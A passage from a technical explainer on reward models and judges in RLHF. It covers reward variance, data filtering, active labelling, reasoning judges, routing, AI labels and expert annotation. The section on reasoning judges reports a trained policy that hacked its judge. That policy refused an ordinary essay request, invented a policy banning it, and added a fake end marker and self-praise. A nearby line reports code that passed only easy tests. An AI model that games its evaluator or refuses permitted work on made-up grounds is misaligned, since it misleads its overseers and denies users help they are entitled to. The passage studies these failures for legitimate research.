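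They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model with each of seven sources of reward, all on the same overall scale. One was a gold reward model. Another kept the gold model's ranking, so it was perfectly accurate, but squeezed the scores together, so their variance was low. The other five were ordinary judges, which correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers. The squeezed judge raised true quality more slowly than less accurate judges with a wider spread of scores. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one ordinary judge did better than the gold model.

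After one pass, the improvement in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation is weak evidence about judges in general, because there were only seven sources and one was designed to have high accuracy and low variance. High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was inaccurate and true quality didn't rise with them.

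Less accurate judges have this advantage only in short training runs. When Razin and colleagues trained for longer, true quality levelled off sooner with the ordinary judges than with the gold model, and sometimes fell. For best-of-N, a perfectly accurate judge is always the best choice, because only the ranking matters. The variance of a judge's scores also depends on the policy. A judge that clearly separates one model's answers may give another model's answers nearly equal scores, so the best judge for one policy may be a poor choice for another.

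A developer can easily check the spread by sampling several answers per prompt from the current policy and comparing the judge's scores. The most direct way to test whether more comparisons would improve the policy is to train one judge on half of the existing data and another on all of it, train a policy with each, and compare the two policies using annotators or a checkable standard. With about 4,900 comparisons, each on a different prompt, this test has an 80% chance of detecting that one policy wins 52% of the time. That is less than a tenth of the 56,000 comparisons needed to raise judge accuracy by one more point in the summary project, and the test directly measures improvement in the policy, which is what the developer wants.

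## Choosing between more comparisons and other ways to improve the judge

If a policy trained with all the existing comparisons is hardly better than one trained with half of them, another batch of the same kind is not worth buying. A developer can instead choose comparisons more carefully, use a judge that reasons, or pay for AI labels, experts or automatic checks. Each option fixes only some causes of failure, so the right choice depends on why the judge fails.

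### Choosing comparisons more carefully

The cheapest way to improve the judge is to discard some of the labels already paid for. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on Anthropic's public comparisons and used it to score both answers in every pair. They then trained a new judge on only the pairs with the largest score gaps and used that judge to train a policy. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answer to the dataset's preferred answer.

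| Policy | Judge trained on all pairs | Judge trained on a random subset | Judge trained on the largest gaps | Share of pairs kept by gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

Filtering by gap beat random selection by 6 to 9 points. Both results are the best among several subset sizes, which inflates them equally. The filter mostly removes unreliable labels. When GPT-4 relabelled a sample, it agreed with the original label on fewer than half of the pairs in the fifth with the smallest gaps, and on 83% in the fifth with the largest.

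Filtering hardly changed the judges' accuracy, but it made their predictions more confident. Wider score gaps can speed up reinforcement learning, which may explain why the policies improved. The filter discards difficult pairs along with noisy ones, and results got worse when Lin and colleagues filtered too strictly. Filtering addresses annotator noise, and their experiment gives no evidence that it helps on hard tasks.

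#### Pairs the judge is unsure of

Developers who choose pairs before paying for labels often look for the ones the judge is uncertain about. This seems to contradict Lin and colleagues' advice, but the value of a label depends on why the judge is uncertain. One more label settles very little if people would split evenly on the pair, but it is informative if the judge was trained on few similar answers. A small score gap doesn't distinguish the two cases, so better methods estimate the lack of training data separately, for example by training several scoring layers and measuring how much they disagree.

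Some studies report gains from choosing which comparisons to label. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports that an uncertainty-based rule produced more accurate reward models and better best-of-N results, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports stronger judges and policies than fixed selection rules produce. Asghari and colleagues say earlier studies cut the number of labels by a factor of two to five. They report a tenfold reduction in their own work, but part of it came from updating the judge and policy during training.

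In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit from selecting which pairs to label. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with an online form of direct preference optimization, labelling either random or selected pairs of the policy's latest answers. Selection gave no consistent advantage in win rate and made each cycle take about 20 times as long. It did protect one fragile model, Gemma-2B, which lost an average of 10 to 12 points on general benchmarks with random pairs, because some runs collapsed, but almost nothing with selected pairs.

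Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule. It picked prompts on which the policy's answers were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest gap in implied score, so it didn't directly target gaps in what the judge had learned. Their labels also came from models and cost little. If each comparison took an expert an hour, a modest saving in labels could justify a 20-fold increase in computing time.

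More seriously, much of the favourable evidence for selecting pairs comes from simulated annotators. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested selection on simulated control tasks, mostly with error-free artificial labels. When a real crowd supplied the labels, no method did better with selected pairs than with random ones. Before paying for a selection system, a developer should label one selected batch and one random batch of the same size and compare the judges trained on them.

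#### Fresh pairs from the current policy

The case for collecting new answers is stronger. No judge reproduces human preferences exactly, so training selects the judge that fits them best on the answers in its data. Once the policy writes different answers, a different judge would fit better. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that even unlimited comparisons of the original answers don't solve this, because they only identify more precisely which judge fits those answers best.

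*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) recommends drawing new pairs only from the latest policy in each round of retraining, because also drawing them from earlier policies costs more and helps little. The older comparisons can stay in the training set.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how quickly judges go out of date. They split nine language models into a weaker, mostly older group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems per attempt, and a stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. Using three base models and three training methods, they trained judges on pairs of right and wrong answers from one group and tested them on pairs from both groups.

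Judges trained on the weaker group's answers were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on the stronger group's answers, with an average drop of 3.6. Training on the stronger group's answers instead raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points, or 4.1 on average. These judges remained usable on the weaker group's answers, scoring between 3.3 points below and 2.1 points above judges trained on that group. Training a judge on the weaker group's answers and then on the stronger group's gave more balanced results than training on either group alone.

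All the judges did worse on questions they hadn't seen in training, so a refresh should include new questions as well as new answers. Singh and colleagues took their labels from an answer key, and human comparisons may help less than those labels.

### Judges that reason before the verdict

Reasoning is meant for judges that can't solve the problem or that rely on surface signs. It helps a lot on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu et al., 2025) cites an 8-billion-parameter reward model that was right on 46.6% of these pairs, slightly worse than guessing, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was right on 78.9%. Size explains little of the difference, since the paper also reports 74.4% for Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model about as large as the reward model.

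Skywork-Reward-V2, the reward model described earlier, reached 93.5% by training on about 40 million pairs, whereas the reasoning models had no special training as judges.

#### What happened when policies trained against them

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) reported that reasoning judges led to better policies, but also found that those policies could be useless to a person. The researchers used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores, then trained policies against the small judges and had the gold judge score the results.

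The small judges agreed closely with the gold judge whether or not they reasoned. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and an 8-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 89.3. But policies trained against judges without reasoning overoptimized severely. Their training scores rose to the maximum while their gold scores eventually fell, and using a larger judge only delayed the fall. Policies trained against reasoning judges kept improving on both scores.

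When the researchers read the answers, they found that one of the highest-scoring policies had learned to deceive the judge. When asked for an essay on personal habits, it refused and claimed that platform policy forbade the request. It then wrote a fake end-of-answer marker, added a note praising the refusal, and invented a policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The researchers inspected more than 100 of its answers, and all of them used the same strategy.

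The gold judge gave these answers high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a public test, Arena-Hard. The policy, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. The study shows that reasoning judges produce policies that the gold judge scores highly, but because the trick can earn high scores, they are weaker evidence of quality than they first appear.

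Reasoning made the small judges harder to exploit only when they had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning. Policies trained against those judges reached high gold scores, but when judges were trained by reinforcement learning alone, the policies' gold scores rose and then fell as usual. Agreement with the gold judge was 79.9 when the judge's reasoning averaged 43 tokens, 86.0 at 200 tokens and 89.3 at 982, and policies trained against the two shorter versions did worse on average than those trained against the longest.

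The researchers used 32 GPUs to train the policy and another 32 to run the judge, for about 120 hours. If a GPU-hour costs $2, running the judge cost about $7,700, enough to buy 3,850 human comparisons at $2 each. Comparing answers in pairs, instead of scoring them one at a time, made training take about six times as long.

A developer who trains against a reasoning judge should regularly have people read some of the highest-scoring answers. If 5% of answers use a trick that a reader would recognise, a random sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one such answer.

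Longer reasoning can't supply evidence that is missing from the answer. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys judges that reach a verdict through explicit checks instead of relying only on the material they are given. Such checks suit tasks where the judge has to establish what an agent actually did, though they take additional computation.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Running a reasoning judge on every pair can be too slow, so Xu and colleagues used it only where a cheaper judge was on unfamiliar ground. They trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on 6,766 human comparisons and gave each new pair an uncertainty score:

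$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of numbers that represents the pair inside the judge, and $\lambda$ is a scaling constant. The matrix $\Sigma$ is larger in directions that fewer training pairs cover, so $u$ grows as a pair becomes less like the training data. Pairs whose $u$ is above a chosen threshold go to DeepSeek-R1. The score is designed to exclude uncertainty that comes from people's disagreement, since a stronger judge can't resolve that either.

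The table shows the results on RM-Bench's 11,943 pairs.

| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, chosen by uncertainty | Accuracy, chosen at random | Hard pairs, chosen by uncertainty | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 44.9% | 518 s |
| 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% | 45.5% | 632 s |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 49.2% | 1,113 s |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 56.9% | 2,200 s |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 65.3% | 3,007 s |
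| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 78.9% | 5,642 s |

Sending 44.1% of pairs gave 69% of the possible gain for just over half the running time. There was no point at which a small share of pairs accounted for most of the errors. Uncertainty correlated only weakly with accuracy (−0.23), probably because the faster judge was often confidently wrong about pairs with a misleading style.

The subject of the question may be as good a guide as the uncertainty score to which pairs should go to the stronger judge. Sending every pair to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy from 59.5% to 95.7% in mathematics and from 54.2% to 87.8% in programming, but only from 91.2% to 92.0% on safety. A developer could send all the mathematics and programming pairs to DeepSeek-R1 and leave the safety pairs with the cheaper judge.

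The effect on policies was much smaller. Xu and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and sent 18.3% of pairs, about 21,000, to DeepSeek-R1. The policy's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 28.1% without routing to 29.8%. It was 28.5% when they chose a similar share of pairs at random, and as low as 26.5% with smaller random shares. Better labels are unlikely to have made the policy worse, so chance differences between runs are probably about as large as the gain.

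Routing also helps only if the second judge is better, which a developer should test on its own tasks. On the chat pairs of RewardBench, DeepSeek-R1 scored 95.5%, slightly below the cheap judge's 95.8%. On the hard pairs above, Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 93.5% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.9%, so replacing a poor reward model may help more than adding a second judge to it.

### Replacing people's labels with AI labels

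AI labels address a shortage of human labels. A language model compares the answers, and the developer trains the judge on its choices. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports spending about $4,000 on 100,000 GPT-4 judgements, or 4 cents each. At that price, the 56,000 comparisons needed for one more point in the summary project would cost $2,240, compared with $112,000 for human labels at $2 each. But the new judge also learns the labelling model's systematic errors, which are likely to be most common on tasks that the labelling model can't solve.

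The developer still needs true labels to find out whether the judge works, and AI labels can replace only some of them. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can reduce the number of true labels needed by at most half.

#### Why the saving stops at half

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model is right. It has true labels for a few answers and a judge's labels for many. The judge may be too lenient or too strict, so the developer measures its average error on the answers that have both labels and corrects for it:

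$$\text{estimate} = \text{average judge label on the large set} + \text{average of (true label} - \text{judge label) on the small set}$$

The developer can also give the judge's labels less weight if they aren't very informative. With the best weighting, the small set is as informative as a set of true labels up to

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times as large, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the true labels and the judge's. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better with the same data. They also prove that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model, so the factor is at most 2.

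An example shows where the limit comes from. If a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, a judge no more accurate than the model will make at least 100 mistakes in grading the 1,000 answers. The most useful such judge catches all 100 wrong answers but also rejects 100 right ones, so only half of the answers it rejects are wrong.

The 800 accepted answers now need no further checking, but a rejected answer is as likely to be right as wrong. The average variance of an answer's true label falls from 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so each true label used with the judge is worth 0.09/0.05 = 1.8 labels without it. For a model that is right on a share $b$ of answers, the factor is $2b$, which is close to 2 only when the model is nearly always right.

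#### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the developer randomly chooses which answers to label and wants an estimate with no systematic error. It also requires that the judge be no more accurate than the model, which fits tasks where judging is about as hard as answering. If judging is easier, the limit is looser, and a judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model could save up to seven-eighths of the labels. Having the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helps somewhat, but the same limit holds for the correction method above.

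Dorner and colleagues found that judges' yes-or-no verdicts usually reduced the number of true labels needed by less than half on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench, a test of chat answers. The exception was when leading models judged Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model.

Skipping the correction can reverse a ranking. Suppose several models correctly answer every yes-or-no question that the judge gets right, and also some that the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as wrong, so the best model receives the lowest score.

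The theorem limits how much a second judge can reduce the number of labelled pairs needed to test a judge. Suppose a developer needs 13,000 labelled pairs to measure the accuracy of a judge that is right 70% of the time. Adding a second judge that is no better reduces this number by a factor of at most 1.4, to about 9,300. The theorem does not limit training a judge with AI labels, because a judge can learn general patterns from imperfect labels.

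### Experts and assisted annotators

Expert time is most useful when ordinary annotators share the same mistakes or the judge can't solve the problem. Krumdick and colleagues found the clearest measured gain. Expert-written solutions raised GPT-4o's agreement with experts from 0.30 to 0.83 on questions it had got wrong. A written solution can also be reused for every answer to the same question, while an expert comparison labels only one pair.

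An alternative is to give ordinary annotators an AI-written critique that points out possible mistakes. If this raised their accuracy from 60% to 70%, a majority vote would need about 15 votes per pair, rather than about 65, to be right on 95% of pairs.

This calculation is valid only if annotators make independent mistakes, which they won't if they all read the same misleading critique. Before adopting critiques, a developer should test them on pairs with checkable answers, showing a critique to half of the annotators. About 360 verdicts in each group give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%.

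Some annotator errors come from carelessness and are cheaper to fix. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites error rates above 20% in many preference datasets and models an annotator who judges some pairs carefully and chooses at random on the rest. Companies usually check annotators by having an expert label a sample of the same pairs, but careful people can legitimately prefer different answers.

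Liu, Wang and colleagues propose showing annotators the same pair again to check whether they make the same choice. On pairs where people split 73 to 27, a careful annotator agrees with an expert 61% of the time and one who guesses agrees 50% of the time, so it takes about 140 checks against an expert to tell them apart reliably. If a careful annotator repeats their own choice 90% of the time, eight repeats are enough. But an annotator who makes the same mistake every time will pass the test.

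The results of these checks can also determine pay. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that, as the number of checks grows, pay in proportion to measured quality approaches the ideal outcome faster than a fixed bonus for passing a threshold. Going from 10 checks to 100 shrinks the shortfall from that ideal about tenfold with proportional pay and about 4.5-fold with a bonus.

It also matters which annotator judges each pair. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes methods that send each pair to the annotator whose expertise is likely to be most useful. A developer can start by sending programming pairs to programmers and ordinary chat to the general pool.

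### Automatic checks, rubrics and learned judges

When a program can check the answer, using the program is usually better than improving the judge. A check removes both annotator error and the judge's bias toward style. Most of the work is in writing the tests or finding the correct answers. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) describes a way to buy correct answers selectively during training when they are expensive.

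Checks fail when they are incomplete. An earlier policy that was rewarded when its programs passed the two easiest tests learned to write faulty code that people found harder to reject. Many tasks also have no complete check. For example, tests can't measure whether advice suits a person's circumstances or whether a summary emphasises the right points.

Developers can combine a check with a learned judge. For programming, the reward could be

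$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any test fails} \\ 0.5 + 0.5 \times \text{judge's score for clarity} & \text{if all tests pass} \end{cases}$$

with the judge's score between 0 and 1. However confused the judge is, a program that fails a test can never beat one that passes them all.

Shen and colleagues chose the reward by task. For reasoning questions, they used automatic checks or known solutions, which protects those tasks from a reward model's mistakes. For open-ended tasks, a Bradley–Terry reward model picked the reference answer that the generative judge used, so the reference could still reflect the reward model's mistakes.

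A rubric, or written list of criteria, gives a judge something specific to look for when no program can check the answer. In the March 2026 study, rubrics written by the gold judge raised an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold judge from 41.7 to 60.9. After that judge was trained on the gold judge's scores, rubrics raised its agreement only from 87.8 to 89.7, and policies trained against it still overoptimized when it used rubrics. Rubrics therefore help most when a developer has few labels for training the judge, and the developer still needs to read what the policy writes.

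### A worked decision

Suppose a judge agrees with single annotators on 80% of easy pairs and 65% of hard ones, and a team has $100,000 to improve it. All figures here are illustrative. At $3 each, the team could buy about 33,000 ordinary comparisons to add to the 64,000 it already has. If doubling the number of comparisons raises agreement on hard pairs by 0.55 percentage points, the purchase would raise it by only about a third of a point.

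The team first spends $12,500 on diagnosis. It takes 500 hard pairs from 100 questions, pays five annotators to label each pair, and pays an expert $50 per question for a verified solution. The judge also scores 65% against verified answers in every row of the table except the first.

| Finding | What to buy | Cost | Likely accuracy on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators agree on only 58% of hard pairs | Five labels on each of 1,000 test pairs, and no training data | $15,000 | Still about 65% |
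| The judge reaches 85% with a verified solution, and a stronger model reaches 80% without one | 500,000 verdicts from the stronger model at 4 cents | $20,000 | 80% |
| The judge reaches 85% with a verified solution, but no available model can solve the questions | 1,600 more expert solutions | $80,000 | 85% on those questions |
| The judge scores 72% on an older policy's answers to the same questions | 10,000 comparisons of the current policy's answers | $30,000 | About 69% |
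| Padding an answer often changes the verdict | 20,000 AI-edited pairs with a known winner, 1,000 of them checked by people | $3,800 | Unknown until a retest |
| A program can check 60% of the hard tasks | 600 hours of an engineer's time to write tests | $45,000 | About 85% |

In the first row, 58% agreement means that even a perfect judge would match a single annotator on only 58% to 70% of the pairs, so a score of 65% may already be close to the limit. The estimate in the last row assumes that the tests are right 98% of the time and that the judge stays at 65% on the other tasks.

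The team may find more than one cause. If a program can check 60% of the hard tasks and a stronger model judges the rest correctly 80% of the time, the team can pay for both the tests and 200,000 verdicts from that model. Together these cost $53,000 and raise accuracy on hard pairs to about 91%. Of the remaining $34,500, the team can spend $14,700 on 4,900 comparisons to test whether the policy has improved, and $19,800 on 6,600 comparisons to retrain the judge once the policy's answers have changed.
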